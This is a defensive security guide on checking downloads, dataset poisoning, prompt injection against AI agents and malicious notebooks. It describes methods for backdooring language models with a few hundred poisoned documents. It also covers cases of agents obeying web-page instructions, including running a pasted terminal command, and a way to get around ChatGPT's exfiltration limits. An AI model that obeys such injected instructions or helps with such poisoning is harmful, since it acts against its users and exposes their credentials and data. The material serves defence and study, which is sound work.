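It is safer to reach a download from an address that the publisher is already known to use, such as one in a bookmark, a contract or the published paper, than from a sponsored search result, even one whose name looks right. This would have avoided the cloned Claude Code pages. It doesn't help if an attacker has broken into the genuine site, as one group that Microsoft follows has done to many ordinary websites since March 2025. A new project may not have a known address, in which case it is better to check two sources that don't copy from each other than to rely on one.

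Then read the domain from the right, using the address bar after the page has loaded. Take this invented address, which uses the ending `.example` because nobody can register it:

`quillsort.example.fast-setup.example/install`

The part of a web address that identifies the site comes before the first single slash. In `company-name.fast-setup.example/download`, the ending is `.example` and the registered domain is `fast-setup.example`. Whoever registered that domain can put anything to the left of it, including another company's name. Some endings have two parts, such as `.co.uk`. On a shared host, the name to the left of the provider's domain belongs to one of the provider's customers. Checking a link before clicking is less reliable. A 2025 campaign that imitated the US Social Security Administration used a Google advertising address as its link, so anyone who checked saw Google's name.

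The domain check fails when a genuine site publishes material from its users, because attackers can post there under the correct domain. According to Push Security, attackers put malicious instructions on public pages at Anthropic's claude.ai, and people viewed them more than 15,000 times before they were removed. In May 2026, ThaiCERT's *Hackers Abuse Google Ads and Claude.ai Chat Feature to Trick macOS Users* (2026) reported advertisements that led to shared Claude chats on the same domain. *Hackers host fake ChatGPT model on its official website* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September attackers used a fake model on ChatGPT's official website to send people to a fake human-verification test.

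The next check is the publisher's account and its history. Following the link from the publisher's own website to its GitHub or Hugging Face account is more reliable than comparing names by eye. A missing letter is easy to overlook, as in the "EleuterAI" of Huynh and Hardouin's PoisonGPT. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page carried a notice that it was not the real EleutherAI, so the demonstration isn't evidence that the name fooled anyone. Huynh said their company hadn't told Hugging Face about the upload beforehand because it expected a weak model with one false fact to have little impact.

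A new account with no visible history is a reason to stop, but an old account may also be unsafe because attackers can steal genuine accounts. YesWeHack concluded that the ChocoPoC attacker mostly used compromised accounts, and the email addresses on some of the fake repositories appeared to belong to students in Indonesia and Turkey.

Popularity is even weaker evidence. The fake OpenAI release on Hugging Face, which delivered a password stealer, reached the site's trending list with over 200,000 downloads, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). HiddenLayer said in its first notice that the count was likely inflated. Fake accounts can also inflate a project's star count. HTTPS, the encrypted connection that a browser may show as a padlock, protects data on its way to the domain in the address bar, but doesn't show whether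 the domain's owner is honest. UNC6032's fake Luma AI site used HTTPS.

It is safer to verify a downloaded file's checksum or signature before opening it. A checksum is a number computed from every byte of the file, so even a small change gives a different number. A signature also uses a secret key that only the publisher should have, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The checksum or public key must come from a separate source, such as the publisher's known site, because an attacker who controls the download page can post a checksum that matches the malicious file.

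A correct checksum only shows that the file is the one the publisher released. It doesn't show that the release is safe or cover packages that the program fetches later. A valid signature may also not cover the whole file. The file behind the fake Claude installer that Trend Micro examined was an archive of real Microsoft packages with valid signatures, and the attackers had added a malicious script to the end.

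Finally, it's safest to refuse any command unless you can say what each part does, which address it contacts and what runs afterwards. The Mac commands that Push Security collected hid the download address in scrambled text and ran whatever they downloaded. Scrambled text alone is reason enough to refuse a command. A genuine check that you're human never requires you to run one. A language model can help explain a command, but attackers also write pages to mislead models.

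This check misses malicious commands that are easy to explain. `pip install -r requirements.txt` installs the packages that a project lists, and thousands of legitimate projects use it, but it also delivered ChocoPoC. A readable command can also contact a domain misspelled by one letter. Trend Micro recommends using a trusted package manager instead of an installation script from a third-party site. This removes some of the risk, but Push Security also found malicious packages with names similar to Claude Code's.

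### A fictional page

Suppose the data scientist with the customer emails is using Quillsort, a fictional text-sorting model from a university laboratory. Someone in a forum recommends "Quillsort 2" and links to `quillsort-models.example`. She ignores the page's professional look, its use of HTTPS and the 9,000 stars it shows.

The published paper gives the laboratory's website as `quillsort.example`. She types that in and finds only version 1, with no mention of the other site. Reading the other site's address from the right, she sees that `quillsort-models.example` is a separate domain, which anyone could have registered. Laboratories do sometimes open a second site, so this doesn't prove fraud.

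The new page links to a GitHub account that is three weeks old, while the laboratory's site links to a different account with four years of work. One of the paper's authors appears in the new account's list of changes, but this is weak evidence because anyone can enter another person's name and email address there. The page also gives a checksum. She could use it to check that the file arrived intact, but not that it came from the laboratory, because the laboratory's site has no checksum for version 2 to compare it with.

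The installation command is short and readable. It downloads a script from `quillsort-models.example` and runs it. She saves the script without running it and finds that it installs six packages, including one she has never heard of.

She has found nothing that contradicts the page or independently confirms it, so she writes to the laboratory at the contact address on `quillsort.example`, not the one on the new page, and keeps using version 1 while she waits. If the laboratory says the new site isn't theirs, she rejects it. If the laboratory's own site links to the new one and publishes a matching checksum, she can accept the download, but she should still find out what the sixth package does before running the script. If the command had contained scrambled text, she would have rejected the page without writing to anyone.

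## Checking web pages that a model will read or train on

A web page can mislead a language model even if it would not fool a person. If a program downloads the page for a training set, the model learns from whatever the page contained when it was downloaded. If an AI assistant opens the page during a task, it reads the page's text along with the user's request and may follow instructions in the page. In both cases the attacker needs little more than a domain and some text.

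### Buying expired domains

Publishers of large image datasets often release only a list of web addresses and captions, because distributing the images would add storage costs and create privacy and copyright problems. If a domain on the list expires, whoever buys it can then control what later downloads from that domain contain.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this split-view poisoning, because the people who compile a dataset and the people who train on it see different content. MITRE lists this exercise as CS0025. In May and again in August 2022, the researchers used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed, and then checked whether it was for sale. At July 2023 prices, less than $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of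 each dataset. For LAION-400M, a list of 408 million images, that is about 40,000 images.

Even new datasets were exposed, though less than older ones. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought the expired domains that hosted 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. The compilers had taken nearly a year to collect the dataset, and some domains had expired in that time.

The researchers also checked whether anyone still downloaded these datasets by buying six domains from each and logging the requests, which came to about 15 million a month. Some came from web crawlers and other visitors who weren't downloading a dataset, so the researchers counted a visitor as downloading one only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's addresses on those domains and those addresses made up at least half of its requests there. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads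 that an attacker could have poisoned. Their server answered every image request with "not found".

To measure the effect, the researchers replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. With 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, they could make the model mislabel a chosen image 60% of the time. They succeeded more than 90% of the time when they tried to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as indecent. MITRE says the researchers showed that poisoning 0.01% of the dataset is enough, but that figure comes from earlier work in which the attacker could also rewrite the captions.

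The study found that the domains were for sale and that people were downloading from them. It showed damage to a model only in a simulation and found no sign of a real attack. In CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images, only one of the larger domains had both a new owner and visibly different images, and that owner was showing advertisements. A similar search of LAION-400M found nothing malicious.

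An attacker could tamper with a dataset built from Wikipedia without owning a domain. These datasets use snapshots of the encyclopedia, made by software that copies articles in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article just before the software reaches it, and the snapshot would keep the edit even if a volunteer removed it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past snapshots that this could work for 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and they expect bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below that figure. They suggested that Wikipedia hold each snapshot for a day and apply moderators' corrections before releasing it.

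### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage, which would make larger models harder to poison.

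The researchers planted backdoors in models. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then gibberish, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the phrase. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

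Gibberish is easy to measure but not very useful to an attacker. The same pattern held in smaller experiments with other backdoors, including one that made a chat model comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. Leading models have far more than 13 billion weights and go through a lot of later training, so the figure of 250 may not apply to them.

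Souly and colleagues assumed that the attacker could get documents into the training data, the step Carlini and colleagues studied. Together, the papers make it plausible that an attacker could plant a backdoor in a language model with a few hundred bought pages. But neither paper tested the whole attack, and the expired domains in Carlini and colleagues' 2023 study hosted images.

### Hashes and ownership records

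The simplest protection is to keep a copy of the collected pages, so that nobody has to download them again. Where cost, privacy or copyright rules this out, the dataset's creator can store a hash of each item. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 is a checksum that nobody knows how to reproduce with a different file. The user recomputes the hash after downloading each item and discards any that don't match.

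The hash has to cover the content itself. The makers of LAION-5B published hashes of each address and caption, which would still match if someone replaced the image. Users also have to check the hashes, but most download scripts for two older datasets ignored them. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets published hashes of their images. The researchers also added a checking option to `img2dataset`, the most popular download tool.

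A hash shows that a file has changed, but not why. If a website compresses an image again, crops it or replaces it with a sharper copy, the hash no longer matches. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Strict checking would have discarded the other 1.8 million, probably almost all of them harmless. A perceptual hash still matches after small changes because images that look alike get similar values, but an attacker can design a poisoned image that passes the check.

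A web page's hash may change even more often than an image's, because a new date or advertisement is enough to change it. Hashing only the text that the training program will use avoids some of these false alarms. Hashing doesn't help if the page was already malicious when the dataset's compiler collected it, or if the attacker can also change the list of hashes.

Ownership records help separate suspicious changes from ordinary ones. If a domain's registration date is later than the date of collection, someone may have bought it since. This check raises false alarms. In CC3M, two domains that seemed to have new owners still belonged to the old ones, who had let the registration lapse. The check also misses attackers who break into a site without buying its domain, and some registration records hide the owner's name.

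### Sorting a million addresses

Suppose the data scientist's public collection of sample text is a list of 1,000,000 addresses, with a hash for each page. Registration records show that 0.1% of the pages, or 1,000, are on domains that have changed hands since the compiler collected them. She quarantines these pages, which means that the training program can't use them until she has sorted them. She then downloads them and compares the hashes, with these invented results:

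| Result of the download | Pages | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| No page | 600 | Drops the address |
| Hash matches | 50 | Returns the page to the dataset |
| Hash differs | 350 | Leaves the page out |

The 50 matching pages are exactly what the compiler collected, so it doesn't matter who owns the domains now, provided she trains on the copies she has just checked. The 350 others could be advertisements, harmless new websites or poison. Leaving them all out removes 0.035% of the dataset, which is probably a smaller loss than the time someone would spend reading them.

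It would be a mistake to keep them because they are so few. If one attacker owned 250 of them, that would be as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed. Spot checks would be unlikely to find them. In a random sample of 100 pages from the full million, the chance of seeing at least one of the 250 is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00025)^{100} \approx 2.5\%$$

She could instead check the hash of every page and ignore ownership. If the pages had changed as much as the images in CC3M, about 333,000 would match, 545,000 would differ and 121,000 would be gone, so she would lose two-thirds of the dataset. Checking ownership first lets her keep nearly all of the 545,000, but she has to trust every site that hasn't changed owners, including any that attackers have broken into. That risk may be acceptable for a model that sorts emails, but for one that approves payments, it might be better to accept only pages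 with matching hashes, even though the dataset would be much smaller.

### Pages that give instructions to an assistant

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the developer's instructions and the web page as a single sequence of text. Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining prompt injection* that nothing in that sequence marks which part is an instruction.

In Greshake's 2023 Bing Chat exercise (CS0020), instructions hidden in a page's invisible text took effect if the user had the page open while chatting, even if the user never asked about it. But Bing Chat could only reply with text, so the attack still depended on persuading the user.

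An agent that operates a computer can carry out a web page's malicious instructions itself. In May 2025, Embrace The Red's *AI ClickFix* adapted the fake human-verification tests that criminals use on people. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked to visit the test page, clicked a button that copied a command, then followed the page's instructions to open a terminal, paste the command and run it (CS0055). According to MITRE, the command only opened the calculator, but it could have run any program. The agent rarely refused, and after small changes to the page's wording it almost never did. The instructions were in plain view, so a search for hidden text would not have found them.

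Both cases are exercises, but real websites now contain such instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency. These sites show that someone is trying the method, but not that any agent has sent money.

Recent assistants still act on text that their users can't see. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude and Codex received a PDF of an algebra quiz with five visible questions and a hidden sixth. Both noticed something odd about the document but solved the sixth question anyway. The extra question was harmless, so the assistants might well have refused a dangerous instruction.

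### How well current models resist

Models have become much harder to mislead in this way, but an attacker's success still depends on the task and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some of the tests were probably much harder to beat than others.

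Claude Opus 5, a later model, did far better. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in 20, so a result of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Real attackers also look for attacks that the tests left out. Anthropic has tested its browser extension against an automated attacker that combines many techniques known to work. This is a demanding test, but it may not predict how the extension handles a new technique. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be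 fully solved. An attacker who publishes thousands of pages also gets thousands of attempts, so it is safer to plan for some attacks to succeed occasionally.

### Checking what the model receives

A person viewing a page in a browser may not see everything the model will read. In *Hidden prompts in web content* (2026), Saxton describes a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants, five of them hidden. The programs that extract text from web pages ignore most of the styling that makes text invisible. They passed on four of the six instructions as ordinary text: a block that the page told browsers not to display, white letters on a white background, a one-pixel element and a visible note. They dropped the other two, which were in a comment in the page's code and the description of an image.

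One check is therefore to compare the extracted text with what a person can see. Browsers can list a page's text without the undisplayed blocks, but the list may still include white text on a white background. Using text recognition on a screenshot exposes more of the hidden text. Many differences will be harmless, such as collapsed menus and screen-reader labels, so it makes sense to look first for text addressed to an AI system or requests for an action. The comparison can't detect visible instructions, such as Saxton's note or the button in the 2025 exercise.

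A website can also send different content to different visitors, as the ClickFix sites aimed at Mac users did. Crawlers, the programs that download pages in bulk, are often easy to recognise. In the 2023 study, 77% of the requests to the researchers' domains listed the same old version of Firefox, which is the default in `img2dataset`. Someone who bought a domain could send poisoned files to visitors listing that version and the original images to everyone else, including anyone checking the site by hand.

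Downloading a sample of pages twice, once with an ordinary browser and once with the crawler's usual settings, preferably from different networks, can reveal whether a site sends the crawler different content. Language, location and advertising will explain many of the differences. A careful attacker may recognise the test, or wait and change the page later, so it's important to give the model the saved copy that passed the checks instead of letting it download the page again.

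None of these checks is reliable enough to protect a password, so an agent that reads the open web shouldn't have access to any credentials. In June 2026 the firm LayerX tricked several AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, into leaking credentials, according to Mascellino's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (2026). Running the agent on a separate computer isn't enough by itself, since, as Embrace The Red points out, an isolated machine may still hold keys or source code.

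Limiting how an agent can send data out helps, but the limits can have gaps. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from composing web addresses, because an address can carry stolen data. According to MITRE, researchers at the security firm Radware got around this by supplying a ready-made address for each character. ChatGPT then leaked the data by opening the addresses that spelled it out.

Most tasks can be split between an agent that reads the web and a separate program that uses its answer. The agent has no credentials, private files or ability to run commands, and it passes on only a short answer in a fixed form, such as a price or a date. The program never sees the page. This protects the credentials, but the answer may still be wrong. One of Saxton's six instructions was to say that the council's £52 subscription was free, and an agent with none of this access could still follow it.

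## How a notebook can hide code and when that code runs

A notebook file, like a web page, can contain more than a person sees on the screen. Hidden code in a notebook normally does nothing until someone runs the cell that contains it. However, flaws in notebook programs have sometimes allowed hidden code to run as soon as someone clicked a link or opened the file.

### What a notebook file contains

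Jupyter saves a notebook as a text file whose name ends in `.ipynb`. As *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* (2024) explains, the file uses JSON, a format that arranges named values inside nested brackets. Here is a complete, harmless notebook with two cells, as it would look in a plain text editor:

```json
{
  "nbformat": 4,
  "nbformat_minor": 5,
  "metadata": {
    "kernelspec": {"name": "python3", "display_name": "Python 3"}
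  },
  "cells": [
    {
      "cell_type": "markdown",
      "id": "intro",
      "metadata": {},
      "attachments": {
        "dot.png": {"image/png": "iVBORw0KGgo="}
      },
      "source": ["# A greeting\n", "![A dot](attachment:dot.png)"]
    },
    {
      "cell_type": "code",
      "id": "greet",
      "metadata": {"jupyter": {"source_hidden": true}},
      "execution_count": 1,
      "outputs": [
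        {
          "output_type": "stream",
          "name": "stdout",
          "text": ["Good morning\n"]
        }
      ],
      "source": ["print('Hello')"]
    }
  ]
}
```

The two `nbformat` lines give the version of the file format. The `metadata` below them applies to the whole notebook, and here it only names the kernel. The first cell holds formatted text with a picture. The picture is an attachment, so its data is stored in the file as a string of letters, digits and symbols. The example keeps only the first eight bytes, but a real picture can fill thousands of characters, so a long scrambled string in an attachment isn't suspicious by itself.

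The second cell holds code, and its own metadata includes the setting `source_hidden`, which makes JupyterLab, the current version of Jupyter's interface, collapse the code. The hidden code prints "Hello", but a reader sees "Good morning" under a thin bar and might assume that the code prints those words. A saved output is only text in the file, which anyone can edit, so it doesn't prove what the code does or even that anyone has run it.

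Keeping code, outputs and settings in one file also makes changes hard to review. Programmers usually compare the old and new versions of a file line by line. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (Jiang, Pressato and colleagues, 2025) points out that if someone reruns a notebook and an image changes, the comparison may list thousands of changed lines when only a few lines of code are different. In one of the paper's examples, the real change swapped two values in a single line, but a large block of saved numbers also changed. A reviewer could miss an attacker's edit among changes like these.

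### From the browser to the kernel

Users normally work with a notebook in a browser. According to Nizry's *More than just data*, an investigation for the security firm Sonar, running a cell makes the browser send the cell's code to a program called Jupyter Server, which passes it to the kernel. The kernel runs the code and returns the result, which the browser displays. On a laptop, all three programs usually run on the same machine. With a service such as Colab, the server and kernel run on another machine.

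The kernel is an ordinary program running under an ordinary account. When it tries to open a file, the operating system checks whether the account may read that file, and doesn't consider who wrote the code. This harmless cell prints the name of the account:

```python
import getpass
print("Running as", getpass.getuser())
```

Notebook code on the data scientist's laptop runs under her own account, so a command that prints the current user name would print hers, and the payload in her tutorial could read the company's cloud key. Jupyter signs the messages that pass between its processes, which helps to stop an outsider from forging them, but the signature doesn't show whether the code is safe.

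The kernel also keeps the results of earlier cells in memory, and the user can run cells in any order. Jiang and colleagues describe developers who renamed a function but missed some of the lines that used the old name. Those lines kept working because the old function was still in the kernel's memory. An attacker could exploit this by redefining a familiar function in a collapsed cell, so that an innocent-looking cell further down does something different. A user who reads only the cell they are about to run could miss the change.

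Anyone who can send commands to the server can run code as the user. By default, the server creates a random token each time it starts and accepts only requests that include that token. The token often appears in the notebook's web address, which matters in one of the attacks below.

### Where code escapes notice

An author can collapse a cell for good reasons, such as keeping a tutorial readable. Colab can also display a cell as a titled form with its code hidden. Jiang and colleagues reproduce part of a notebook from Google DeepMind in which one cell is titled "Imports". Few readers would expand a cell with such a routine title.

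Code can also sit beyond the right-hand edge of the screen, because many notebook editors don't wrap long lines of code. In a narrow window, a reader may see only the first half of this line:

```python
print("Hello")                                                                                ; print("Hello from the right")
```

When code in a notebook is too far to the right to be seen, the horizontal scroll bar may be the only clue that it is there. A long run of empty lines can also push code out of view.

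Encoding hides the meaning of code that is in plain sight. The next example uses base64, a common way of writing any data with letters, digits and a few symbols:

```python
import base64
exec(base64.b64decode("cHJpbnQoJ0hlbGxvJyk="))
```

The second line turns the string back into `print('Hello')` and runs it. Anyone can decode base64, but it hides the code from someone who is skimming and from a simple search for suspicious words. The long line in the data scientist's tutorial could have worked like this. The command `exec`, which runs text as code, is a better warning sign than the string, since notebooks also store pictures as base64.

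A Python notebook can contain lines that aren't Python. A line that starts with `!` goes to the computer's command shell, so `!echo Hello` prints a greeting without Python's `print`. A line that starts with `%` is a "magic" command, a shortcut that the kernel provides. For example, `%run greeting.py` runs a separate file. Jiang and colleagues often found people misusing magic commands in their own notebooks, by mistyping them or choosing the wrong one, which suggests that many readers wouldn't recognise a harmful one. A checking tool that is built only for Python may be unable to read these lines.

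Readers also get used to running such lines without thinking, because many legitimate notebooks start with them. The DeepMind notebook, for example, begins with a cell of `!pip install` commands that set up packages on Colab, with a comment that people using their own computers can skip it.

The harmful code may be in a separate file that the notebook loads. A cell can import a helper file from the same folder or download one when it runs. If the cell downloads the file, whoever controls the download address can show reviewers a harmless version and replace it later, much as the buyer of an expired domain can change the pictures in a dataset. Saving a copy of the notebook doesn't prevent this, because the copy will download the new file too.

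Finally, a saved output can contain code, such as JavaScript, that runs in the browser rather than in the kernel. Charts that the reader can zoom may depend on such code, and so do widgets, which are interactive controls such as sliders and maps. An attacker's script that runs inside the notebook's own page may still be able to run code in the kernel by sending commands to the server as if it were the user.

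A search of the raw file can find most of these features, but they all have legitimate uses. People also share code they haven't read closely, so the person who shares a malicious notebook may be another victim. Jiang and colleagues cite research on 2.7 million GitHub notebooks, which found that 70% of code snippets were copies and that half of the notebooks had no unique snippets.

### Code that runs when the user runs a cell

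Tony Piazza's July 2022 Colab exercise (CS0018) shows how much an attacker can do without a software flaw. MITRE divides it into eight steps. First, the attacker writes a notebook containing obfuscated code. The victim then finds the notebook on a public website or receives a link to it, and opens it in Colab, which does not yet run the code.

The victim then runs a cell that connects the notebook to their Google Drive. This is a common step in machine learning, often done to load training data or save a finished model. Colab displays a permission request, which warns that agreeing will "permit code executed in the notebook to modify files in your Google Drive". MITRE's summary says this request appears when the user opens the notebook, but its more detailed account says it appears when the cell runs. A person who only opens the notebook to read it is safe from this attack.

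The warning is correct, but users could easily underestimate it. It covers modifying files, but a thief only needs to read them. The wording that MITRE quotes also omits the user's photos and contacts, which the same permission exposed. The warning includes advice to review the notebook's code first, but the harmful part won't be there if the notebook downloads it in a helper file.

Once the victim accepts, the malicious code can treat the Drive as an ordinary folder. In MITRE's example, a one-line search for files ending in `.pt`, a common ending for models saved with PyTorch, finds one called `checkpoint.pt`. The notebook then installs `ngrok`, a legitimate tool that gives a program on a private machine a public web address, which the attacker can use to browse the Drive. MITRE lists the resulting harm as the last two steps of its example.

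MITRE presents connecting the Drive and running the malicious code as separate steps, but the victim might not notice a difference. Someone who runs the whole notebook sees one permission request, and the remaining cells run after they accept it.

HiddenLayer's *Crossing the Rubika* apparently describes the same work, which it credits to a security tester who uses the name 4n7m4n. It adds that a malicious notebook could open a reverse shell, a connection that lets the attacker run commands on the Colab machine. It also warns that attackers could hijack Amazon's notebook service, SageMaker, in a similar way. Neither account names a victim.

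No update can prevent this attack, because Colab worked as designed. Google could make the warning clearer or limit the permission to a single folder, but a user who wants a notebook to train on private data has to let its code read that data.

### Code that runs when the user views a notebook or clicks a link

People often open notebooks by strangers, so Jupyter has a trust model to make viewing them safer. According to Nizry, a notebook from someone else starts untrusted, and Jupyter removes any JavaScript before displaying the contents, so an active output shouldn't run. Once the user runs a code cell, the notebook becomes trusted, and Jupyter records a signature for it in a database on the user's computer. Jupyter also has a command for marking a notebook as trusted without running it.

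In Jupyter, "trusted" means that the user has accepted the notebook. Jupyter doesn't check whether the code is safe. An untrusted notebook can be just as dangerous to run as a trusted one, because the kernel executes any cell the user runs, whatever the notebook's trust status. The trust model protects people who are viewing a notebook, but it would not stop the Colab attack.

Nizry found a gap even in this limited protection. It is listed as CVE-2025-59842 in the public catalogue of software flaws. It affected users of JupyterLab Desktop, which runs JupyterLab as an ordinary application and opens `.ipynb` files when the user double-clicks them. Each time, the application starts a private server on the user's computer with a new random token.

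Links in an untrusted notebook should open in a new window that has no connection to the notebook. Jupyter added this protection to links before it had finished displaying mathematical formulas, so links inside formulas were left unprotected. If the victim clicked one, the attacker's page replaced the notebook in the same window.

The desktop application let any page in that window request the server's details, and it returned the server's original address, which included the token. The attacker's page could then use the token to upload a second notebook, mark it as trusted and open it. Opening it ran the attacker's code on the victim's computer after one click on a link, without the victim running any cells.

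Nizry reported the problem on 14 August 2025, and Jupyter's maintainers corrected the handling of links eight days later. On the day of the report, they announced that JupyterLab Desktop would receive no more security fixes. They never fixed another flaw Nizry had found in JupyterLab Desktop, which could let an attacker run commands if the user connected to a malicious server address. Nizry advises people to use a different program.

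Nizry also examined the Jupyter plugin in JetBrains' programming tools, such as PyCharm. In the worst case, a user with a notebook tab open could lose control of the computer by visiting a malicious website, without opening a malicious notebook (CVE-2026-25847). The demonstration relied on an additional plugin that let web requests open a terminal and paste text into it, so the danger depends on what else the user has installed. JetBrains fixed the flaw in PyCharm 2025.3.2, released in January 2026. All of Nizry's findings are research demonstrations.

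ManageEngine's *QRSwapper analysis* describes a simpler use of notebooks in a real campaign, where attackers used language models to write convincing software pages and published them as Colab notebooks. The attackers designed the pages to rank well in search results, and ManageEngine suspects they chose Colab partly because Google owns it. A download link led to a fake Reddit site, then to a fake file-sharing site, and finally to a malicious archive.

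The campaign shows that criminals use notebooks as lures, but the victims ManageEngine describes clicked links and downloaded a file rather than running hidden code in a cell. Jupyter's trust model wouldn't have helped them, because it allows ordinary links in any notebook, including links to dishonest websites. The same checks apply here as on other download pages.

### Code that runs when the user opens a notebook

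marimo is a newer notebook program that saves its notebooks as Python files instead of JSON. A harmless one looks like this:

```python
# /// script
# dependencies = ["marimo"]
# ///

import marimo
app = marimo.App()

@app.cell
def _():
    print("Hello")
    return

if __name__ == "__main__":
    app.run()
```

The first three lines are metadata in a standard format called PEP 723. Python ignores any line that starts with `#`, so a reader may take these lines for comments, but other programs read them. Here they only list a package that the notebook needs, though marimo also accepted its own settings in the same place.

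Some of those settings could start a program. marimo supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI assistants to outside tools and data. The tool may be a small program on the user's computer, called an MCP server, which marimo starts with a command from its settings. According to SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-75149*, marimo didn't properly filter the metadata before combining it with the user's settings. An attacker could therefore add an MCP server to a notebook's metadata and choose the command that starts it.

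According to the CVE Program's *marimo < 0.23.15 Code Injection via MCP Server Configuration* (2026), marimo ran that command when the user opened the notebook in edit mode, before any cell had run. Edit mode lets a user see and change the code, so opening the notebook to check whether it was safe would have set off the attack. The record for the flaw, CVE-2026-75149, credits Gregory Tan with finding it.

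The security company GajShield notes in *Marimo notebook flaw could run MCP commands before cells execute* that the command ran with the user's permissions. It could therefore reach the same files and keys as a malicious cell. GajShield adds that automated systems may be attractive targets if they open notebooks in a mode that allows editing, because they often hold more powerful credentials than a programmer's laptop.

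The second flaw, CVE-2026-67618, let an attacker use the same metadata to steal a user's OpenAI key. marimo can send questions to an AI service at an address given in its settings, and a notebook could override the user's address with its own. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-67618 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, when the user opened the notebook and made an AI request, marimo sent the request to the attacker's address. It also sent the user's key, which it took from an environment variable.

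This attack needed one more action than the first, since the key wasn't sent until the user opened the notebook and then asked the AI for something. But the user didn't have to run a cell, and asking the AI was a normal use of the program. The key never passed through the notebook's code, so even a careful reading of every cell would have found nothing wrong.

Marimo 0.23.15 fixed both flaws on 23 July 2026, before either record was published in August. The new version accepts only approved kinds of settings from a notebook and discards any that concern AI services, MCP, code completion, secrets or the server. This is stronger than blocking known bad commands, because an attacker can always write a new one.

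OSV's *CVE-2026-67618* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, lists marimo releases from 0.1.0 to 0.23.14 as affected. It doesn't identify the change that introduced the flaw, so some of the oldest versions may be safe, but that is no reason to keep using them. SecurityWeek recommended updating to 0.23.0 or later to fix CVE-2026-39987, an earlier flaw that attackers used to break into exposed marimo servers, but 0.23.0 still has both of the later flaws.

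| Case | What the victim does | Affected versions | Fixed in | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colab and Google Drive (CS0018) | Runs cells and grants access to Drive | Doesn't depend on a version | No fix | Researcher's demonstration |
| CVE-2025-59842 | Clicks a link in an untrusted notebook | JupyterLab before 4.4.8 | JupyterLab 4.4.8 | Researcher's demonstration |
| CVE-2026-67618 | Opens a notebook and makes an AI request | marimo before 0.23.15 | marimo 0.23.15 | Reported flaw |
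| CVE-2026-75149 | Opens a notebook in edit mode | marimo before 0.23.15 | marimo 0.23.15 | Reported flaw |

None of the four is a known criminal attack. In August 2026, GajShield reported no confirmed use of CVE-2026-75149 by attackers, and the official entry for CVE-2026-67618 doesn't mention any attacks. But the technical details are now public, and an attacker would only have to persuade someone with an old version to open a file.

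Jiang and colleagues mention that Jupyter has also had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2024-43805, which let a malicious notebook run an attacker's script in JupyterLab when the user opened it. Reading a stranger's notebook in a plain text editor is therefore safer than opening it in a notebook program, because the editor displays the metadata without acting on it.

### A study that found no security problems in notebooks

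Jiang and colleagues studied 8,647 notebooks from GitHub and 1,038 from Kaggle, a site that hosts data science competitions, and reported finding no security issues in the notebook documents themselves. This does not show that malicious notebooks are rare, because the study was looking for programmers' mistakes and its methods were poorly suited to finding malicious code.

For GitHub, the researchers began with the 1,000 most popular notebook projects and kept 376 that were active and involved real software development. They searched for changes whose descriptions contained words such as "fix", "bug" or "patch", and examined 230 bugs by hand. They would have found a malicious line only if someone had already noticed it and described its removal in those terms. They also compared mainly the Python code in the cells, so they could have missed a harmful setting in the metadata or a script in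 a saved output.

On Kaggle, the researchers took notebooks from the first 20 pages of the site's rankings and searched the records of past runs for error messages, which they found in 89 notebooks. Code can steal a key without producing an error, so this search would probably miss it.

The sample would leave room for many malicious notebooks even if the researchers had checked every file perfectly. Suppose that the 8,647 GitHub notebooks were a random sample and that a share $p$ of all notebooks were malicious. The chance of finding none would be 5% when

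$$(1-p)^{8647} = 0.05$$

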